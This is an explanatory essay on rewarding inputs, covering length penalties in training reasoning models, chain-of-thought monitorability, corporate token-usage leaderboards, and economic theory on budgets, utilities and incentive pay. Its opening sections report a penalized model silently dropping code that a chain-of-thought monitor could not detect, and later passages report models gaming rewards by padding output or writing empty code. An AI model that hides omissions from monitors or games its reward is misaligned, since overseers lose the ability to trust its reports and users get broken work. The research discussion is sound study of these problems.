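Another task was to move one method out of a Python class into a separate function and return the complete code. The most heavily penalized model made the change correctly but often stopped copying the class at the point where the method had been, so a user who pasted the reply over the original file would have lost working code. On the two problems that Feron and the co-author examined, the missing code needed no edits. When they reordered the class so that a later method did need one, the model's performance fully recovered.

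### What shorter reasoning reveals

A language model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect these omissions, because the penalized model didn't mention that it would leave code out. This matters for safety because developers use such monitors to look for misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't show. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* gives length penalties as one reason to expect chains of thought to become less informative, since the penalties reward a model for compressing its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

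That finding is about length in general and doesn't establish what happens when a penalty shortens the reasoning. Arora and Zanette tested this more directly by giving their 7-billion-parameter models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. When the hint changed a model's answer to D, they checked whether its chain of thought contained a word such as "Stanford" or "professor".

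| Model | Share of influenced responses that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 62% |
| α = 0.05 | 58% |
| α = 0.1 | 48% |
| α = 0.2 | 52% |
| α = 0.4 | 52% |
| Ordinary model without reasoning training | 30% |

All the penalized models mentioned the hint less often than the original model, though a larger penalty didn't always reduce mentions further. They still mentioned it far more often than a model that hadn't learned to reason at length.

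Feron and a co-author got the opposite result with a stricter test. They had another model judge whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason for the answer, whereas a word search counts a response as open if it mentions the professor, even if it then claims to work out the answer independently. Under the stricter test, disclosure increased with the penalty, both in Arora and Zanette's models and in two that Feron and the co-author trained. When they counted mentions instead, they reproduced the original results within the margin of error for all but one model.

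The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as disclosure. After the penalty, a monitor that flags any mention of a suspicious hint would catch fewer cases, while one that relies on the model's stated reasons would catch more. The position of the hint in the question also changed the rates considerably, so neither set of percentages is a general measure of openness.

The increase in openness is hard to explain. Short responses were more open to begin with, but about 59% of the increase in the most heavily penalized Qwen model remained after controlling for length. The penalized models were also more likely to admit using the hint when asked afterwards.

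None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and all were trained on mathematics, where a model that answers correctly has little to hide. A length penalty might have a different effect when a model can earn reward through a shortcut and benefits from not mentioning it. The evidence so far supports treating OpenAI's concern as a risk to test for, but it doesn't show that length penalties usually make models less open about their reasoning.

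### When a penalty works

The safest time to introduce a length penalty is after a model has learned the task. Arora and Zanette began with models that could already reason, as did Aggarwal and Welleck. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order at a larger scale, for a reasoning model from the South Korean company NAVER. NAVER first trained the model for accuracy, then used L1-Exact's reward for about 300 steps to teach it to follow a token budget, and finally used L1-Max's reward for about 100 steps to remove unnecessary length. The budgets ran from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, which left much more room for hard problems than L1's limit of 4,000.

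The price should also depend on the question. One method in the optimal-length study, ALP, uses the reward

R = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − β × L × max(a, 1/G),

where a is the share of the G responses to that question that are right. With eight responses, a token costs eight times as much on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once. The method behind Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement on AIME was ALP. The study doesn't show that this particular adjustment is the best one, because ALP, Arora and Zanette's discount and a third method called DRPO all produced similar curves. The discount adapts to difficulty too, since it compares each response only with right answers to the same question.

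ALP also penalises the length of wrong answers, so it would favour the shortest wrong answer on questions the model never solves. The study avoids this by using *DAPO*'s training recipe, which leaves those questions out.

Right answers should score above wrong ones whatever their length. The Kimi formula ensures this if the weight is below 2, and the discount always does. But under L1-Exact, a right answer that misses the requested length by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer of exactly that length. DRPO goes further and gives every right answer a positive learning signal, so training never discourages a long solution just because shorter ones exist.

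Even a reward that ranks answers correctly can lower accuracy. Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their reward is fully accurate and uses the shortest correct answer, but the proof assumes that the model can learn to answer every question correctly. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time with long reasoning and 60% with short reasoning, and that these lengths are one standard deviation above and below the average. With α at 0.4, the average reward is 0.50 for long reasoning and 0.54 for short reasoning, so training favours the less accurate approach. Lowering α to 0.05 changes the average rewards to 0.67 and 0.59, so training favours long reasoning.

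## Companies that ranked staff by AI tokens used

In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies encouraged staff to use AI by tracking how many tokens each person used. Some employees raised their counts by giving AI pointless tasks, much as DeepEyesV2 had earned its bonus by writing empty code. People in the industry called this "tokenmaxxing".

Software engineers tend to use the most tokens, because a coding agent calls a language model repeatedly as it works. Each call sends the model the earlier conversation and any relevant files, and all of that text counts toward the total. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a study at the software company JetBrains by Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), found that a typical call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it returned. An agent left running can therefore use a huge number of tokens while producing very little.

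### Meta's leaderboard

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models, using data on more than 85,000 staff. It listed the 250 people who used the most tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In April, The Information reported that staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some had left agents running for hours to raise their token counts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

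Reports differ on the period over which the top user used 281 billion tokens. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, writes that this person "averaged" 281 billion but does not say over what interval. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives roughly 280 billion as the person's total for the 30 days. This is much more plausible, because a daily average of 281 billion would mean that one person used 14% of all the tokens at Meta. The 30-day total is about 0.5% of the company's tokens and 400 times the average per employee.

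At $5 per million tokens, the top user's total would cost about $1.4 million. Gergely estimates in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the whole company's total would cost $900 million at list prices, or perhaps $100 million or more with the discounts Meta probably gets. These are rough guesses, since the price depends on the model and token type.

The leaderboard wasn't official policy. Meta had a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the news broke because, according to the closing notice, its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that it hadn't asked for the closure.

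Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, which colleagues could see from their prompts. A Microsoft engineer who feared being seen as someone who "uses too little AI" said they asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. At Salesforce, one tool showed engineers a minimum expected spend and another showed what their colleagues had spent, so many aimed to spend slightly more than the average, which keeps rising if everyone does that. These accounts don't show how many people padded their counts or what share of the tokens they wasted.

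Some executives encouraged heavy use. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells chips for running AI models, so it benefits when companies use more tokens. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Even if that's accurate, one example doesn't show that a less able engineer would benefit from spending as much.

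### Amazon's leaderboard and its later warnings

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Employees built a leaderboard called KiroRank, after the company's coding tool, Kiro. In May, the Financial Times reported that staff were using MeshClaw, an internal program for creating agents, to run unnecessary tasks and increase their token counts. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one employee told the newspaper, as quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

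Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on May 29. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had begun with "good intentions" but had added costs because employees inflated their usage, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was still a test version used by only some employees, and that the company discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity.

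In new guidance for its engineers, published in October, Amazon called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity and warned that turning them into targets could raise costs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Under the guidance, an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should document why and tell a manager.

The same guidance defends tracking AI use, on the grounds that the figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It suggests that managers ask the lightest users why they use so little and check whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match. This is safer than ranking staff, because a high count prompts managers to check results instead of giving a reward. The correlation is weak support for making token use a target, since it may hold only while people have no reason to inflate their counts.

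### Budgets and caps

Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that the link between token spending and new features "is not there yet". The overspending isn't evidence that engineers padded their token use, because about 95% of them used AI coding tools, and ordinary work by that many people could exceed a budget that underestimated demand.

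Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay for Uber's US software engineers, whereas Huang's standard was 50%.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also restricting staff use of AI. Even modest use is expensive for large companies. A Bain consultant quoted in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) gave the example of 20,000 developers spending $200 a month each, or $48 million a year. She said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month.

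A cap limits padding, as the 1,000-token limit did in the Netflix project, but it also restricts useful work. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, can also cut off someone's access when their spending jumps within a day, until they confirm that the spending was deliberate. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that this check had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's systems.

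### Why managers counted tokens

Managers who encouraged heavy use mostly wanted staff to experiment with unfamiliar tools and find good uses for them. Early on, usage was often the only thing they could count. Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI providers don't share the content of conversations by default, so the company that pays usually sees only the number of tokens. Better products or higher revenue may take months to appear and are hard to trace to one person's use of AI.

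Shopify's experience is the best argument for a leaderboard. The company introduced one in 2025, when many developers had not yet tried AI tools. Thawar looked into what the heaviest users were doing, so anyone padding their count risked an embarrassing conversation. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a similar view from Scott Wu, whose company makes a coding agent. He considers the emphasis on usage "directionally correct" but would rank engineers by output.

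There is firmer evidence from a Chinese medical-device company that a usage target can get people to start using AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied about 5,000 of its employees, who had access to an internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated failures. Another 31.2% of employees first used the assistant in the next month, and 9.1% in the month after. The jump was large, though some of these employees might have started anyway.

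Many employees did only what the rule required. Among those who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Gong and colleagues could read the queries, and they classified 31% as repeated, personal or unrelated to work. Nobody has measured this kind of padding for the leaderboards at Meta or Amazon.

The company later halved the quota, but its branches made the change at different times, and some never did. This let the researchers compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced queries by about 29 per employee per month, and around 90% of the reduction came from repeated or off-task queries. The number of useful queries didn't change significantly.

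Among more than 500 sales employees, monthly sales rose by 7% under the lower quota. Gong and colleagues think that staff moved from padding to more valuable uses of the assistant. The time saved is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because avoiding 26 useless queries a month would save less than an hour if each took two minutes. The branches weren't randomly assigned dates for the change, although their sales had followed similar trends before it.

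The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it doesn't show whether having no quota would have been better after the first few months. Its quotas also count queries, which are easy to pad because a short question counts as much as a long task. A token target gives more credit for padding that uses more tokens and therefore costs more.

In a simulation, *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) told some AI agents to use as many tokens as possible and others to get correct results at the lowest cost. The second group cost much less and did slightly better on software problems. This shows that extra tokens can be useless, but it doesn't show how employees would respond to a leaderboard, because the agents were explicitly told to maximise token use.

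### What happens to output when AI use rises

Agarwal and colleagues compared token use with commits, which are saved sets of code changes, for 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled between weeks, commits were only about 10% higher. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would go with about 37% more commits. Among weeks in which engineers made similar numbers of commits, token use near the top of the range was 39 to 240 times that near the bottom.

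The extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for tasks besides writing code, such as research and planning, in 89% of their evaluations of an agent. Up to about two fifths of token use didn't vary with the week's code output, and neither the data nor a token ranking can separate valuable work from padding.

Code output is an imperfect measure of results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from line completion to agents that work alone.

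| What the researchers counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. More new apps appeared, but their total usage in the first three months didn't rise in any of the four app marketplaces studied.

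The gap between commits and releases suggests that a company could see a large, genuine rise in coding activity and still overestimate how much more software it would finish. The gap isn't evidence of padding, because the study didn't measure tokens or test a target. The results may not apply directly to Meta or Amazon, since the data leave out most internal company software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set a target for merged pull requests rather than tokens. In June 2025, its technology chief asked engineers to double their number within a year, using AI tools with no spending limit. The researchers followed 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

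Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the company's main coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7 times. Total AI spending probably rose less sharply, because these figures leave out another tool that the company was phasing out. Token use can rise sharply without a token target, so a rising bill alone doesn't show that people are padding their use.

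He and colleagues found little sign that developers had gamed the pull-request target. Splitting work up to raise the count would have made pull requests smaller, but the typical one grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that developers later reversed didn't increase. However, the extra length is weak evidence of extra value, because AI tools produce so many more lines. Each reviewer also handled twice as many pull requests, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, neither of which the target measured.

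The study also shows why a token ranking can look more informative than it is. The heaviest AI users increased their output the most, and the lightest gained nothing. But early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they started using AI, so heavy use may be a result of high productivity as well as a cause. The top of a token leaderboard may therefore include many of a company's best engineers, even if telling everyone else to use more tokens would barely improve their work.

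## Public budgets, regulated utilities and paid pupils

Governments, regulators and schools were rewarding inputs long before companies counted tokens, and economists have measured some of the effects. In one trial, paying children for an input seems to have worked better than paying them for results, at least for some of them. Economists have also worked out when an input measure should help, and much, but not all, of that reasoning applies to training a model.

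### Budgets that expire

US federal agencies must commit most of their annual funding by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends. An agency loses whatever is left, so its managers gain nothing by saving. They also have good reason to hold money back early in the year in case something urgent comes up. If nothing does, they reach September with money to spend and little time to decide how to spend it.

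Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, looked for this rush in federal procurement data. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. At that rate, the last week accounts for nearly 9% of annual spending, compared with under 2% if agencies spent evenly.

Information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. This is stronger evidence of waste than the surge in spending, because the held-back money might go to good projects that had been waiting. Managers may have picked weaker projects or rushed the contracts, and the deadline could have caused either.

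Liebman and Mahoney also analysed the gains from letting agencies carry unused funds into the next year. The Department of Justice could already carry over some of its information technology funds, and its year-end projects showed no comparable drop in quality. This is what one would expect from the incentives, although the evidence comes from only one department.

Suppose an agency has $1 million left in September. The only project available yields 60 cents of value per dollar spent, but the agency expects to find one next year that yields $1.20. If the money expires, the agency does better to fund the poor project and get $600,000 of value than to get nothing. If it can keep the money, waiting is worth twice as much. But if managers expect the budget office to cut next year's funding by whatever they save, they again gain nothing by waiting and have reason to spend the money on the poor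 project.

### A permitted return on capital

A regulator that wants to stop a monopoly from overcharging can limit the monopoly's profit to a percentage of the capital it has invested. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a firm under this rule has a reason to invest too much. They applied their model to the American telephone and telegraph industry.

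Let K be the firm's capital, L its labour and R its revenue. Each unit of labour costs w, each dollar of capital costs r a year, and the regulator allows a return of s. The rule is

(R − wL) / K ≤ s.

When the firm is at the limit, R − wL equals sK, so its profit after paying for capital is

R − wL − rK = (s − r)K.

This has the same form as (b − c)L, the bonus net of the penalty in the opening section's equation. If capital costs 10% and the regulator allows a 12% return, every extra $100 of capital adds $2 to the permitted profit. The firm still has to collect that profit from its customers, which stops its capital from growing without limit.

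To find the firm's best mix of capital and labour, maximise

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK),

where λ is the profit the firm would gain if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. It lies between 0 and 1 when the limit applies. Write R_L and R_K for the revenue from one more unit of labour and of capital. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

- R_L = w
- R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

The firm hires labour until the last worker adds revenue equal to the wage. But it keeps adding capital even after the last dollar of capital adds less revenue than it costs, because that dollar also raises the profit limit. A cost-minimising firm would choose inputs so that R_K/R_L equalled r/w. The regulated firm's R_K/R_L is lower than r/w, so it produces its output with too much capital and too little labour.

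For the result to hold, the allowed return must be above the cost of capital and below what the firm would earn without regulation. Both conditions appear in the passage that Corey (1971) quotes from Averch and Johnson.

Suppose, for example, that output is √(KL), labour costs 1 per unit, capital costs 10% a year, and customers buy 12.8/p² units at price p. Without regulation, the firm would earn 30% on its capital.

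| Allowed return | Capital | Labour | Output | Price | Profit | Cost above the minimum for that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no effect) | 25 | 2.5 | 8 | 1.26 | 5.1 | 0% |
| 20% | 46 | 3.1 | 12 | 1.03 | 4.6 | 2% |
| 12% | 100 | 4.0 | 20 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| Just above 10% | 131 | 4.4 | 24 | 0.73 | almost 0 | 15% |

At an allowed return of 12%, the firm spends 10 on capital and 4 on labour, or 14 in total. It could produce the same output for about 12.6, with 63 units of capital and 6.3 of labour. Customers are still much better off than without regulation, since the price falls by more than a third.

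The lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* point out that the distortion grows as the allowed return gets closer to the cost of capital, contrary to what people often assume. The last column of the table illustrates this. When the allowed return is exactly 10%, profit is zero whatever the firm does, so it has no reason to control its costs. The regulated firm in this example produces more than an unregulated one would, but the notes explain that in other cases a regulated firm might cut labour so much that its output falls.

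A firm can also buy equipment that is overpriced or produces nothing, which the notes call gold plating. In the example, the firm could keep its output at 8 and buy 38 units of useless capital, bringing its return down to 12%. Its profit would be 1.3, less than the 2.0 it earns by using its extra capital. So gold plating isn't always the best response to a reward for inputs, even when nobody checks for it. It becomes more attractive when extra output would lower the firm's total revenue, because useless equipment raises the profit limit without pushing down the price.

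Averch and Johnson also concluded that a regulated firm may expand into another regulated market even if it loses money there, because the added capital raises the total profit it is allowed to earn. As long as it can recover the loss from its original customers, it may drive out lower-cost competitors.

Researchers have found it hard to establish whether real utilities behave this way. More than two decades after the original article, Rothwell and Eastman, in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, described the thesis as still controversial, despite extensive testing since 1974. The tests differed in their methods and results, and almost all used the return that utilities actually earned as a stand-in for the return regulators allowed. The two can easily differ. If fuel prices rise before the regulator approves a higher electricity price, the utility earns less than its allowed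 return, and the test uses the wrong value for s.

According to the lecture notes, the evidence broadly suggests that utilities use too much capital, but different types of plant are hard to compare. American utilities also rarely charged more at busy times, which the notes cite as another sign of this bias. Higher peak prices would reduce the capacity a utility needs, and it earns its profit on capacity.

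In practice, the incentive is weaker because regulators audit investments and take time to approve new prices. During that delay the firm keeps any savings it makes, so its profit depends on its costs.

### Paying pupils to read

The best-known evidence in favour of paying for inputs comes from American schools. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports randomized trials that paid out $9.4 million across 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago. About half of the roughly 27,000 pupils were in schools that offered payments. Dallas paid for an input, reading books, while the other two cities paid for test scores or grades.

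The table shows the effect on separate achievement tests, for which pupils were not paid. Effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about 4 in every 100 other pupils.

| City and grade | Payment | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second | $2 for each book | $14 | +0.012 | +0.079 |
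| New York, fourth | Up to $25 for each of ten tests | $139 | −0.026 | +0.062 |
| New York, seventh | Up to $50 for each of ten tests | $232 | +0.004 | −0.031 |
| Chicago, ninth | $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C | $696 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The trials could reliably detect only effects of 0.15 or more, so smaller benefits remain possible. The payments cost little enough that even a small benefit could justify them.

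The case for rewarding inputs depends on splitting the Dallas results by language. Reading scores rose by a statistically significant 0.173 among pupils who took the English-language test. Scores fell by 0.118 among pupils in bilingual classes, who took a test in Spanish, although that drop could be due to chance.

This is weaker than the claim that first drew attention to the trials. In slides from the previous year, Fryer (2010) reported that well-designed incentives gave pupils the equivalent of 2.2 to 3.1 extra months of schooling. In the working paper, Fryer concluded that paying for inputs raised achievement and paying for outputs didn't. That paper also covered Washington. Middle-school pupils there earned up to $10 a day for attendance, good behaviour and other measures such as completing homework, according to the US Education Department's research arm, the Institute of Education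 Sciences (2010). The published version leaves Washington out, so its evidence for paying for inputs comes from one group of pupils in one city.

That group's gain could be due to chance, since Fryer compared many subgroups and this was the only informative split. He doubts this, given the size of the effect and earlier research on the benefits of reading. The amount of money doesn't explain the difference between cities either. For a test-score gain of 0.25, a Dallas pupil would have earned about $14, compared with about $32 in Chicago.

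Fryer's first explanation is that pupils didn't know how to raise their scores. Researchers in New York followed twelve pupils and their families and found them excited about the money. At one school, pupils voted almost unanimously for a "law" that would give them the paid tests every day. But when the researchers asked how they could earn more next time, pupils talked about reading the questions more carefully or not rushing. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or reading the textbook. In Dallas, by contrast, pupils were paid to read books, so they only needed to know how to read one.

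The results on the paid tests fit this explanation. Paying seventh-graders in New York for their scores did not raise those scores, and the paid pupils scored 0.115 below unpaid pupils on the final mathematics test. Chicago pupils, however, improved their grades slightly and passed about half a course more than the comparison group.

Fryer offers three other explanations. Pupils may have known what to do but lacked the self-control to work for a reward several weeks away. They may also have needed things they couldn't control, such as better teaching. Evidence for this was inconclusive. In New York, the payments seemed to help fourth-graders more if they had better mathematics teachers, but the pattern reversed in seventh grade. Finally, test scores may have seemed to depend too much on luck to be worth working for. The New York tests adjusted their difficulty to each pupil's answers, so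 a pupil who was doing well could quickly face material the class had never covered.

The Dallas program also made reading, the input it paid for, hard to fake. To earn the $2, a child had to score at least 80% on a computer quiz about the book, taken in the school library with only one attempt allowed. The books had to be at the right reading level, and the school paid for no more than 20 a semester. The scheme that worked in the Netflix project also combined a quality check with a cap.

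Even so, the trial can't show that the money made children read more, because nobody counted the books that unpaid pupils read. The payments may also have harmed some pupils. Children in bilingual classes read 6.4 of their 15.3 books in English, and Fryer suspects that this set back the weakest readers, who were receiving intensive teaching in Spanish.

### How pay draws effort away from other work

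If that suspicion is right, the payments took effort away from something they didn't reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a general theory of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their main example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity or clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and more effort on one can make effort on another more costly. Suppose an employer can measure task 1 exactly but can't measure task 2. The best rate of pay per unit of effort on task 1 is then

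α = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and k is the amount of effort on task 2 that the worker gives up for each extra unit on task 1. If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 4 and k is 0.5, the best rate is 3, although the measured work is worth 5. If k is 1.5, the best rate is −1, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is valuable. Errors in measuring task 1 push the rate closer to zero, because a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for uncertain pay.

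They also show that a fixed wage can be best. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to do careful work, which isn't. The builder cares only about the total hours worked, and will work some of them without a bonus. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, every hour spent on careful work costs the builder money, so all the effort goes into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder has no preference between the two and will follow the homeowner's wishes.

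Suppose the job's value is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Ten hours split evenly produce a value of 25, while twelve hours spent on speed alone produce nothing. The bonus makes the builder work more but leaves the work worthless. The proof relies on the extreme assumption that careless work is worthless however quickly the builder finishes, but it doesn't assume that the builder dislikes risk.

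Instead of changing the rate of pay, employers can limit the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or split the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. They can then give the first person strong incentives without causing harder-to-measure tasks to be neglected.

### When an input measure adds information

The theory so far gives reasons for caution about rewarding anything easy to count. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives a reason to use more than the outcome. An employer who cannot observe effort directly should also use any signal, however noisy, that adds information about effort to what the outcome shows, provided the signal is free to collect and use.

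In one of the article's examples, a repairman's effort determines a machine's average running time. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a flat 0.25, and the machine would run for an average of 1 unit of time. If the owner sees only the actual running time x, the best contract pays (0.25 + 0.5x)². The repairman then carries the risk of bad luck, and the average running time falls to 0.5.

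Now suppose the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control. If the owner knows which part broke, the owner can pay more for a given running time when the failure wasn't the repairman's fault, and so encourage the same effort for less money.

To state the rule exactly, let x be the outcome, y the signal and a the effort. The signal is worthless if the probability of seeing x and y together can be written as

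f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a),

because effort then affects only the part that depends on x. Once the employer knows the outcome, the signal reveals nothing more about effort. Otherwise it has value. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes this as a result that economists regard as the most robust in their work on hidden effort, and extends it to cases that Holmstrom's method doesn't cover.

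A token count could pass this test before anyone rewards it and fail afterwards. Suppose 80% of careful responses run past 1,000 tokens and 40% of careless ones do. A long response is then twice as likely if the model was careful. If a length bonus pushes both figures to 95%, the count no longer helps tell careful responses from careless ones. This can't happen in Holmstrom's model, where the signal depends only on real effort and luck. His later model with Milgrom allows for workers who manipulate the measure.

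The signal doesn't have to be collected every time. Holmstrom notes that an employer can save money by investigating only after a bad outcome. Similarly, *VeriGate* scores a model's reasoning steps only if every answer the model gives to a question is wrong.

### Which parts apply to training a model

These economists weren't writing about language models, so applying their results to training is an inference. The clearest similarity is that whoever increases the input doesn't bear the full burden of doing so. An agency gives up nothing by spending money that would otherwise expire, and a utility recovers the cost of its equipment from customers. A model in training loses no reward by writing more tokens unless the reward includes a penalty for length.

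Training also has the problem of unmeasured quality. When *Stop Summation* added up scores for reasoning steps, the model moved from solving problems to planning how to solve them, much as the builder moved from care to speed. Where a program can check the answer, developers can give the bonus only for right answers, an advantage over Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, who has no way to measure care. Under their theory, the bonus should be weak or absent for tasks without a reliable checker.

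Their account of why quality suffers fits models less well. The builder has limited hours, but a model can finish its reasoning and then add filler, so padding needn't displace useful work until the response nears its length limit. The Netflix model's accuracy collapsed anyway, possibly because each training update changes the same network that does the reasoning, so learning to write filler can damage other abilities.

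Fryer's explanation, that pupils don't know how to raise their scores, also describes something similar to a model that fails a question on every attempt. In both cases, rewarding a step that the learner can already take may help, if that step leads towards the result.

The standard economic argument for monitoring inputs doesn't apply to training reasoning models. Holmstrom assumes that workers dislike risk, which makes it expensive to tie their pay to a noisy outcome. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk, because the employer can tie pay to the outcome instead. Training aims to raise a model's average reward, so there is no risk aversion to compensate for. Noisy outcomes are still a problem because training needs more samples to distinguish good responses from lucky ones. An input measure is therefore worth adding only if it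 saves more computation than it uses, and the step rewards in Singh and colleagues' main comparison did not do so.

A model also has no budget to protect from one year to the next, so letting it carry unused tokens forward wouldn't change its behaviour unless developers built that rule into the reward. A model can also pad its output without intending to cheat. A manager can plan extra September spending after reading the rules, and employees can start inflating their counts the day a leaderboard appears, but training can reinforce padding only after the model has produced some by chance.

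This difference affects which safeguards work. Holmstrom points out that if an employer can observe effort exactly and impose heavy penalties, even rare checks deter shirking, because workers know they might be caught. But a model in training learns from the penalties it actually receives. If a developer checked one response in a hundred, about 92% of groups of eight responses would contain no checked response, so padding in those groups would still earn its full reward.
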